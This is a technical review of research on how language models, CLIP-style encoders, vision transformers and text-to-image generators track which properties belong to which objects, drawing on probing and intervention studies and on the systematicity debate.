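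Moving the activation for Box Z along the direction changed the model's answer about the box's contents. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. A third step should have produced coat, the next object in the list, but the answer stayed at map. Dai and colleagues explain that each order number occupies a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay in the same stretch or skip one.

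Order of mention differs from position in the text. Filler words at the start of a passage shift every later token without changing which box comes first, and Dai and colleagues used such passages to separate order from position. The distinction also reconciles their result with position independence, because the names' activations already encoded the order when Feng and Steinhardt moved the names past each other.

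Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses these order numbers to produce an answer. In what they call a lookback, the model copies a marker to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information the model may need. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the answer will appear. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches the information stored there.

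The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each filled a container with a drink, then asked it what a character believed a container held. In one example the right answer was coffee, the second drink in the story. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token with one from another story, where the answer was tea, the first drink in that story. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered tea. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, the first drink in the original story.

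Beer was the first drink in the original story, though it was not the answer to either question. The vector in those layers evidently held a reference, "the first drink", and the model then retrieved the drink itself a few layers later. The model had computed that reference in an earlier lookback, using the order numbers of the character and the container.

Language models do much of the work of matching properties to entities when a question arrives. *Language models use lookbacks* suggests this is because a model processes the text before the question appears, so leaving addresses beside useful information is more efficient than answering every possible question in advance. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a similar strategy when facts change. If a story swaps the contents of two boxes, the model keeps compact information about the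 swap and applies it while retrieving the answer, instead of rewriting its record of the whole scene.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) likewise found that a model rereads a binding from its source. In passages about two entities with different colours, a probe at one entity's token recovered that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler.

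### Three ways to find a pair

Feng and Steinhardt mostly tested two or three pairs, as did Prakash and colleagues. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested up to 20 pairs and found that order numbers alone cannot explain how models handle longer lists. They distinguished three mechanisms that normally lead to the same answer, and designed pairs of passages in which the mechanisms lead to different answers.

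The original passage is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves (tea). The second passage shuffles the pairs to "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves (pie). The researchers ran the model on both and copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model would retrieve its answer. The model's answer in the first run then depends on what kind of reference that vector contains.

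| Mechanism | Reference carried over from the second passage | Resulting answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

The lexical mechanism answers a question by looking up the name that the question mentions. The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question asks for the name instead, as in "Who loves tea?", where the answer is Tim. Attention only looks backwards, so Tim's token can't hold the information that Tim goes with tea, because "tea" comes later in the text. The model can instead store a pointer to Tim at the token "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it back to Tim.

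To distinguish a pointer to an answer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second passage so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. Copying the vector at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later did, so the model could output the word once retrieval had taken place.

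The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two binding tasks, and two of those models on all ten of their tasks. They consistently found that, with 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers when it pointed to the middle.

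The positional signal is less precise for groups in the middle of a list. When the copied vector pointed to the tenth group, for example, the signal was spread over the groups around it, and many answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from those neighbours. The spread grew as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. A probe was also less accurate at distinguishing middle positions in longer lists, so the imprecision comes at least partly from how the model records order, not just from how it uses that record.

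Lexical and reflexive signals are sharper because each boosts a single group. The model relies mostly on the lexical signal when the answer is the last item in its group, and mostly on the reflexive signal when the answer is the first. For items in between, it uses both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours the answer from group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

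The three mechanisms point to the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one group and nothing to the rest. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of their interventions on Gemma 2 2B, then compared the predicted probabilities with Gemma's on held-out cases.

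On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A version in which position alone picks exactly one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly. This comparison somewhat overstates the formula's advantage, because position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84 when its signal can blur, depending on the item the question asks for. The blur therefore explains a good deal of the formula's score, and the two sharper signals explain much of the rest.

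Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model is very consistently correct when the three mechanisms point to the same group, as they do in ordinary use. Errors become likely when the more precise signals weaken and the model has only a rough position to go on. Filler text seems to cause this. When they put up to 500 tokens of irrelevant sentences between groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of a long text.

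### How training changes the mechanism

If lexical lookup is more reliable for long lists, a model that depends on order should gain from training that makes order useless. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that training on images has this effect, even for tasks that involve only text. They trained a small 12-layer transformer on a two-step puzzle. The model reads about a red circle and a green triangle, then reads that the circle is item a and the triangle is item b, and has to say which item is red.

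The model was trained on puzzles with at most eight objects and solved those perfectly, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 per cent on longer lists of up to 32. The researchers then continued its training, still with at most eight objects, first on pictures of the coloured shapes instead of text descriptions and then on a mixture of 20 per cent pictures and 80 per cent text. Its average accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent.

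Using the intervention from *Mixing Mechanisms*, Buzeta and colleagues found that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its final layer, whereas the model with image training relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. In the text puzzles, the third object was always at the same place in the sequence, so the model could use position as a shortcut. This failed in the pictures, where a shape could appear anywhere. The model kept using the lexical mechanism when it went back to text. Image training does not remove every use of position, though, because VLMs also use position IDs to pick out objects by their place in an image.

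Pictures also take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the gain from image training might have come from practice with longer sequences. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the text pairs. The model could not attend to these tokens, but they shifted everything after them to later positions. This raised the text-only model to 57.5 per cent, so longer sequences explain only part of the gain. Image training and the meaningless tokens together reached 83.6 per cent.

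The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with the VLMs built on them, using a text task with the same two steps. Average accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent in the language model to 63.5 per cent in the VLM in the third generation, from 34.5 to 39.9 in generation 2.5, and only from 30.6 to 30.8 in the second. All three VLMs relied more on the lexical mechanism than their language models did. But this shift was larger in the second generation than in 2.5, even though accuracy barely rose in the second, so the change of mechanism does not by itself explain the size of the gains.

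Varied text can have a similar effect to images. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on passages with two entity–attribute pairs, then swapped the markers inside the networks. With arbitrary words in both roles, the swap made the network give the other attribute every time. This happened 44 per cent of the time when each training word served only as an entity or only as an attribute, and 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five words. Narrow training evidently let the networks solve the task in other ways.

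The network's design mattered far less. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention that takes in the whole passage at once, and the swap worked every time there too. They do not know how such a network implements the markers, but the result shows that a network can learn them without a transformer's query-and-key lookup, at least on short, artificial passages.

### How many pairs a model can hold

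If the markers for different pairs blur together, that should limit how many pairs a model can keep apart. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models increasingly long lists that paired entities with tasks, then asked for one entity's task. They define capacity as the number of pairs at which recall first falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with a single pair. Among 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the median capacity was 3 pairs for those with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for the newer ones.

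Size does not explain this gap well. In Pythia, an older family, capacity stayed between 3 and 6 while the number of parameters grew 29-fold. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, the most the test could measure, but was only 16 at 7 billion. Finer measurements on small models suggest that size matters more than newer training, because capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82 and the researchers found no separate effect of training. But that analysis included only three newer models, too few to settle the question.

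The measured limit also depends heavily on the test. When Buzeta and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 language models lists of up to 400 pairs of people and the cities they live in, the models averaged 96.6 per cent. A limit of 16 pairs therefore describes one model on one kind of list. The capacity test is better evidence that recall declines gradually as pairs are added, as one would expect if the markers become harder to tell apart.

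The limit on what a single token can hold is tighter. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote passages that described eight characters in turn and trained a probe to read the characters' traits from Qwen3-32B. At the tokens describing one character, the probe could also recover the previous character's trait. The model kept the two traits separate by storing them in nearly unrelated directions, a "current-entity" slot and a "prior-entity" slot.

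If Alice is tall and Bob comes next in the list, Bob's tokens also carry the information that the previous character is tall. The model used this prior-entity slot only for some purposes. When Bogdan and Lindsey altered the information in it, the model's answers about who came after Alice changed, but its answers about who is tall changed only when they altered Alice's own tokens.

This arrangement should fail when a sentence forces two bindings onto one token. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and asked them to complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. The token "food" has to carry both the link between Alice and preparing and the link between Bob and consuming. Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B often failed.

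Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where they can store each verb at a different name. So the difficulty came from the shared token, not the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered even the hard version correctly. Nobody has yet shown how, because their internals are closed to outside researchers.

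### The challenge from 1988

These results bear on an old argument about whether neural networks can bind properties to entities at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared neural networks, then called connectionist models, with "classical" theories of the mind. These theories hold that thoughts consist of symbols that combine according to rules, much as words combine into sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are not committed to thoughts having this structure and so cannot explain how thinking works.

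Their best-known evidence is the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if both thoughts have the same parts in different roles. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for neural networks. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a symbol system out of neurons, they implement the classical theory instead of offering an alternative to it.

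Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument rested on a false assumption, since many researchers had already tried to give neural networks structured representations. Those researchers were adding structure deliberately, whereas binding IDs appeared in ordinary language models without anyone building them in.

These markers are symbol-like in the sense that matters for the dispute. The same marker works for any name or country and carries over from one task to another. When researchers swap markers, the model changes which property it assigns to which entity, which is the kind of role swap in the John and Mary example. The strong claim that such networks cannot bind is therefore false.

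The markers are less like symbols when many are in use. Neighbouring markers in the middle of a list overlap, whereas variables in a computer program stay equally distinct however many there are. A third step along the ordering direction can also land on the same object as the second. A defender of the classical theory could call this a poor implementation of symbols, but a critic could answer that people also lose track of long lists, which would be unexpected if they used perfect symbols.

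A weaker version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still holds. They wanted systematicity to follow from the way a mind is built, and in neural networks it does not. Li and Webb also trained networks to continue simple patterns such as ABA and ABB. When every word had a fixed role in training, the networks still scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but swapping their internal role markers had almost no effect on their answers. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. The much larger models that understood "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food" separately, but not in one sentence, show the same kind of gap. Whether a network binds reliably depends on what it has had to learn, and training on ordinarily varied text has been enough to produce markers without anyone designing them.

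## What image and text encoders record about which features belong together

Tracking which property belongs to which thing helps a language model predict the next word in varied text. CLIP, the encoder behind many vision-language models and image generators, learned from a task that seldom requires this. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into one summary vector. Training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar vectors.

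### Why contrastive training rarely rewards binding

CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ images with their captions. The model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ for every combination. For image $i$, training then reduces the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

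where $\tau$ is a number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. A mirror-image term makes each caption pick out its own image.

Suppose an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and the other captions in the batch describe a wedding, a bus and a bowl of soup. An encoder that records only red, blue, cube and sphere finds the right caption easily. It has trouble only if the batch also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere", because it gives that caption the same similarity score as the true one. The right caption's probability then cannot exceed one half, so the loss for that image is at least 0.69. If this happens to one image in 10,000, ignoring binding adds only about 0.00007 to the average loss.

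CLIP training typically uses batches of 16,000 pairs or more, according to *SuperCLIP* (2025). Large batches expose the model to many kinds of object, but the combinations that would teach finer distinctions are rare and inconsistent in web captions. Better captions alone do not solve the problem, since contrastively trained models performed worse when researchers replaced all the original captions with richer, rewritten ones.

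*Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) shows how quickly the training signal can run out when Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, is fine-tuned in batches of 128. The loss fell below 0.00001 within a few tens of steps, because the model learned to separate each image from the easy wrong captions long before it could separate the hard ones. On three sets of detailed captions, the average similarity between two captions was between 0.84 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between a caption and the one most like it was between 0.92 and 0.94.

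### The bag-of-words tests

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can tell which property belongs to which object. They built 28,748 test cases from photographs in which people had labelled the objects and their properties. In each case, the model had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the properties swapped, "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It behaved much like a "bag of words", a representation that lists the words of a text without their order. Two other models of the time, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88 and 87 per cent, so the task was not unreasonably hard.

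The researchers also explained why standard tests had missed the weakness. Those tests measure retrieval, which means finding an image's caption among thousands. When the researchers shuffled the words in every caption, or cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models lost only a little accuracy. A model can therefore do well at retrieval without using the structure of a sentence or a scene, and contrastive training optimises for retrieval.

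To fix this, they fine-tuned CLIP with hard negatives in each batch, which are wrong captions that closely resemble the right one. They made these by changing the word order of captions, and they also added images similar to those already in the batch. In a later comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 71 per cent on swapped properties, up from CLIP's 63, and 81 per cent on swapped relations, such as "a horse eating grass" versus "grass eating a horse", also up from 63.

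### Binding inside each encoder

When a model fails to match images with captions, either its vectors don't record which properties belong to which object, or the comparison between them doesn't use that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated these causes using computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped, it scored 58, 53 and 50 per cent on three datasets, close to chance.

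The researchers then trained a linear probe for each kind of object, for example to predict the colour of the cube from a single CLIP vector. The probes were 95 to 99 per cent accurate on image vectors and 99 to 100 per cent accurate on text vectors, compared with 12 or 25 per cent for guessing. No pairing of colour and object appeared in both the training and test scenes, so the probes could not succeed by memorising pairings.

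As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to report which properties were present, not which objects had them. Probes still scored 66 per cent on the image vectors and 85 per cent on the text vectors. Encoders evidently keep some information about binding without being trained to, so comparing CLIP with guessing makes its scores look a little too impressive.

As the number of objects grew, probe scores stayed above 80 per cent on text vectors but fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent on image vectors. The researchers suggest that text keeps objects apart because each object has its own token, whereas an image encoder has to separate the objects itself.

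If both encoders store the pairings, but differently, a simple mapping between them should fix the mismatch. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied every text vector by one matrix, which they trained with swapped captions as hard negatives. Accuracy on the two-object scenes rose to between 94 and 97 per cent. The directions in which the two encoders stored an object's colour had been nearly unrelated, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.20, and the matrix raised these to between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers think the mismatch arose because the contrastive objective never depended on binding, so training did not push the encoders to store it in the same way.

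The same method helped less on real photographs, raising the score on swapped properties from 63 to 69 per cent. Retraining all of CLIP raised it only to 71. Misalignment therefore explains nearly all of the failure in simple scenes with two objects, but only part of it in photographs. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that training centred on individual concepts, such as "black sweater", can improve binding without swapped captions, both in the patch tokens and after the encoder pools them into one vector. For that caption, the trained model attended less to a sign in the background than SigLIP, its starting point, did, and still attended to most of the sweater.

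### How many bits of binding a vector holds

Huang and colleagues made the scenes much more crowded and applied their measure of binding, $I(O;Z\mid F)$. It equals the information a representation $Z$ holds about the objects, $I(O;Z)$, minus the information it holds about the features, $I(F;Z)$. The subtraction is valid because the objects determine the features, so $I(O;Z)$ is exactly the sum of $I(F;Z)$ and $I(O;Z\mid F)$.

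To calculate each term, the researchers compare uncertainty before and after seeing the representation:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

$H(O)$, the uncertainty about which objects a scene contains, follows from the rules for generating the scenes. The researchers estimate $H(O\mid Z)$, the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known, from a probe's prediction error.

Their main test used 8 colours and 8 shapes, giving 64 possible objects. For each image, they picked 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then chose 18 of the 36 combinations and scattered them over the image without overlap. Knowing which colours and shapes are present therefore reveals little about which objects the image contains, since half of the combinations are absent. In the test images, the entropy of the set of objects, $H(O)$, was 39.9 bits, which corresponds to about a trillion equally likely sets. The colours and shapes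 present accounted for only 7.0 of those bits.

Huang and colleagues ran these images through DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. They trained probes on its summary token and on the full set of patch tokens. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, while a quadratic probe also multiplies them in pairs. The deep probe was a small neural network. For the patch tokens, they used a probe that uses attention to find the relevant patches and then applies a quadratic readout.

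| Representation | Probe | Bits about objects (of 39.9) | Bits beyond features (of 32.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 31.0 |

The best probe recovered 48.5 per cent of the information about objects from the summary token and 92.2 per cent from the patch tokens. Probes for features alone removed 91.2 per cent of the errors of a trivial guess with the summary token and 91.6 per cent with the patch tokens. Compressing the image into one vector therefore lost little information about which colours and shapes were present, but about half of the information about which ones belonged together.

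The linear probe recovered almost no information beyond the features, but the quadratic probe did nearly as well as the deep network. A quadratic probe that used one set of weights for all red objects, another for all squares, and so on did only 2.4 bits worse. So the summary token seems to store an object largely as a product of a colour part and a shape part.

This could help explain CLIP's trouble with captions. For a given caption, the comparison with an image is a linear function of the image vector, so it cannot use information that appears only when numbers in that vector are multiplied together. This explanation is tentative, because DINOv2 is a different encoder and the linear probes of Koishigarina and colleagues did well on CLIP. Their scenes usually contained two objects, though, and the probes' accuracy on images fell as scenes became more crowded.

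Huang and colleagues found similar limits in vectors that joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. On scenes with 7 colours and 7 shapes, CLIP's vectors held 47.7 per cent of the information about which features belong together, beyond what is known from the features alone. A CLIP encoder that took larger images held 56.4 per cent, and DINOv2-Large held 41.8 per cent. On photographs, the three encoders held between 40 and 47 per cent. The share also fell when objects hid one another, dropping in a separate test with DINOv2-Large from 58.7 per cent with a high camera to 45.0 per cent with a low one.

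The researchers caution that a model may never use the information their probes can decode. A VLM that receives DINOv2's patch tokens would have nearly all the information it needs for these scenes, but it could still answer wrongly if its language model looked up the wrong patches. A better probe might also recover more than 48.5 per cent from the summary token, although the much larger deep network did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, which suggests that little remained to find.

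### Whether patches record which object they belong to

For the patch tokens to support binding, the encoder should have some record of which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this directly. They trained a probe to take the vectors of two patches, $x$ and $y$, and estimate the probability that both lie on the same object:

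$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\!\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\right)$$

The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pick out the relevant part of each vector, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation closely resembles how attention matches a query to a key, so an attention layer could use the same information.

On photographs with labelled objects, the probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy with DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. An encoder trained to classify photographs reached 84.2 per cent, CLIP 82.9, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, only 76.3. All four have broadly the same architecture, so the ability depends on the training objective. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 develops it because its training requires consistent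 representations of different views of the same scene, which encourages the model to represent the objects that the views share.

The probe could also distinguish objects of the same kind, which is necessary for counting. Li and colleagues showed DINOv2 two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it grouped patches by individual object and separated the two identical cars. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. The same-object signal in DINOv2-Large peaked about 78 per cent of the way through the network, and information about position also faded in the deeper layers. An encoder's last layer may therefore be better for identifying the kinds of objects in a picture than for counting them.

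To test whether the grouping signal matters, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the vectors that carried it among the patches of an image. A score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 out of 100, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they added the true grouping, the score rose to 37.0. The shuffling experiment assumes that the probe separates the grouping signal cleanly from other features. The researchers tested the signal's effect only on outlining objects and regions, and they do not claim to have shown that it improves performance on tasks such as counting.

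Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for the source of the signal. Gestalt psychologists had proposed that people see parts of a scene as one object when their edges form a continuous curve. Tartaglini and Lepori generated images with two identical blobs, so that the objects could not be distinguished by colour or shape, and trained the same kind of probe on seven vision transformers. For comparison, they rotated the patches or rearranged them within each object, which broke the outline but kept the patches' contents.

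The probes generally did better on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, so continuous outlines help the encoders group patches. The probes still did far better than chance on scrambled blobs, because nearness and similarity also help with grouping.

The researchers then searched for attention heads that follow contours. They moved one patch on a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours and measured the attention from the neighbours to that patch. In some heads, attention was highest when the patch completed the curve and fell as the patch moved away. Rotating the patch, which kept its pixels but broke the curve, also reduced the attention. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and heads that followed contours in the blobs tended to do so in line drawings and photographs too.

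Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average made the probes worse, usually more so on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Removing these heads was often more selective than removing random ones, though not in every model. Contour following is therefore one of several contributors to the same-object signal. Its importance in photographs, where colour and texture also separate objects, is still unknown.

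### The case for object slots

Some researchers think a network should have separate places for objects built in, instead of having to learn to group patches. The best-known design is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It starts with a small set of vectors called slots. Each slot queries the patches, as in ordinary attention, but the weights for each patch add up to one across the slots. The slots therefore compete for patches, because more weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot then updates itself with the weighted average of its patches, and the process repeats several times until, ideally, each slot describes one object.

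In an ordinary transformer, two queries can attend equally strongly to the same patch, and nothing forces the network to divide a scene into objects. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks lack a mechanism for grouping features flexibly as the scene changes. Critics of vision transformers point out that they process an image in a single pass, whereas the brain seems to refine its representation of objects over repeated passes. There is also evidence that attention in vision transformers groups patches by surface similarity and favours the most striking parts of an image. If each object has its own slot, a system can move, remove or recombine objects by changing individual slots, and counting becomes easier.

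Li and colleagues reply that a plain transformer can learn to group patches into objects through training. Their probe found this ability in three kinds of encoder that nobody had designed for it, which is strong evidence against the claim that plain transformers lack it. They propose strengthening it through better training objectives or small changes to the architecture. Slot Attention is hard to scale and train because it is an additional module outside the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest that early slot models may have learned features less well for a similar reason. A designer must also choose the number of slots, and if a scene contains more objects than slots, some objects have to share a slot.

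The evidence from plain transformers is mixed on whether image encoders need an explicit mechanism, such as slots, to keep objects separate. A plain transformer can learn to separate identical cars, but it blurs them together in later layers, and an encoder trained with a different objective barely learns to group patches at all. Slots would make the separation explicit and preserve it. The probes do show that a well-trained network does not need an explicit mechanism to represent objects, at least up to its middle layers.

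### What the words of a prompt carry

Image generators depend on a text encoder much as VLMs depend on an image encoder. Most generators use the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, so they avoid the bottleneck of a single summary vector, but each token's vector already contains information from other words.

In the prompt "a red cup", the encoder's attention layers move information about "red" into the vector for "cup", which leaves the generator less to infer. The same process can also cause errors. In CLIP's text encoder, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so in "a red apple and a blue cup" the vector for "apple" cannot contain "blue", but the vector for "cup" can contain both colours. In "a cup that is red", the vector for "cup" does not contain "red". CLIP's training does little to keep these vectors accurate because, as *Magnet* (2024) points out, the contrastive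 loss acts only on the end-of-text token.

Padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own, can also carry the prompt's content. CLIP's text encoder has room for 77 tokens, and generators fill the unused places with padding. Language models normally block attention to padding, but CLIP's text encoder does not. According to *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), this lets the padding tokens take in the meaning of the words before them.

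*Magnet* describes an experiment that separated these routes. The researchers encoded an object's name with and without a colour. Before generating an image, they swapped vectors between the two versions to remove the colour from the object's own vector only, from the end and padding tokens only, or from all of them. The end and padding tokens significantly affected the object's colour in the image. Information about colour can therefore reach the generator through tokens that belong to no particular object, and a prompt with two colours would mix them in those tokens.

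*Padding Tone* (2025) seems to contradict this. It replaced either the prompt's tokens or the padding with "clean" padding from an empty prompt, and generated 5,000 images for each condition. Padding made almost no difference in Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a frozen CLIP encoder. Images made with clean padding matched the prompt as well as the originals did and, as a set, were almost indistinguishable from them. Replacing the prompt's tokens instead produced images that had little to do with the prompt.

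Two differences may explain why the results disagree. The *Magnet* experiment changed the end token together with the padding, so the end token could have caused most of the effect. *Padding Tone* used CLIP to measure how well an image matched its prompt. CLIP barely distinguishes a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere, so it would miss many changes in colour binding.

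In newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens update one another throughout the process, so a padding token that starts out empty can acquire information. *Padding Tone* replaced the prompt's tokens with clean padding before every attention block in FLUX, so that only the original padding could carry information. The resulting images had a CLIP similarity to the prompt of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an empty one. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the image was cosy but did not match the scene well. In FLUX, padding seems to carry the look of an image more than its objects.

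Padding can carry much more information when the text encoder is trained together with the generator. In one such system, built on the language model LLaMA, images made from the padding alone matched the prompt better than images made from the prompt's own tokens. Methods that look for information about an object only at its own word would miss much of it in such a model.

### From CLIP to T5 to language models

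Early diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion used CLIP. Google's Imagen then used T5, an encoder that learned from text alone by filling in missing words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated in 2022 that this was why Imagen followed complex descriptions better. PixArt-α also used T5, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combined it with CLIP. Qwen-Image uses a large model from the Qwen family. According to *TextTIGER* (2025), the limit on prompt length also rose, from 77 tokens for CLIP to 512 for T5 and 4,096 for Qwen-Image.

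Comparing these generators cannot show how much the encoder matters, because they also differ in size, architecture and training data. PixArt-α, for example, did worse than SDXL on GenEval's two-colour prompts, although SDXL used only CLIP encoders. Two research teams have therefore trained otherwise identical generators with different encoders.

*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 generators trained with 12 encoders. All used the Stable Diffusion 2 architecture and the same 46 million captioned images. The researchers tested them on 1,600 prompts, each labelled with the skills it requires, and used GPT-4o to score how well each image matched its prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1 and vary by up to 0.003 by chance. In the table, "similar objects" refers to prompts that require telling things apart, such as a gorilla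 and a mechanical monkey.

| Text encoder | Layers used | All prompts | Attributes | Counting | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Last | 0.622 | 0.612 | 0.529 | 0.425 |
| T5-XXL | Last | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | Last | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.576 | 0.526 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of all | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| bge-Gemma2 | Average of all | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.745 | 0.744 |

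T5 was far better than CLIP, especially at telling similar objects apart. Mistral-7B, a language model with more parameters than T5, was worse than T5 when the generator received only its last layer, the usual practice at the time. Rescaling and averaging the vectors from every layer made Mistral better than T5. A single layer from the middle of Mistral scored 0.725 overall, compared with 0.675 for the last layer. This is probably because the last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word, and the information most useful for describing the current word peaks in earlier layers. Averaging hardly changed the results for T5, which is not trained to predict the next word.

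Given the gorilla prompt and Mistral's last layer, the generator drew one gorilla with robotic parts and no monkey, and the attention for the word "monkey" fell on the gorilla. With the average of all layers, it drew two separate animals. When a prompt asked for only the largest tomato to be red, the generator drew several red tomatoes with the last layer and one with the average. Neither image had a red tomato larger than the others.

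Larger encoders improved the attribute and counting scores, but unevenly. In the Qwen2 family, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the attribute score from 0.654 to 0.679 but the counting score only from 0.575 to 0.588. In the Gemma2 family, going from 2 to 9 billion raised both scores by about 0.06.

*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking of text encoders. Its generator is a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, trained on 1.5 billion images. On GenEval, the generator scored 72.6 out of 100 with a language model as its text encoder, 70.4 with CLIP and 65.3 with T5-XXL. On T2I-CompBench, the CLIP version scored highest, with 51.4 against 48.6 for the language model and 48.0 for T5-XXL.

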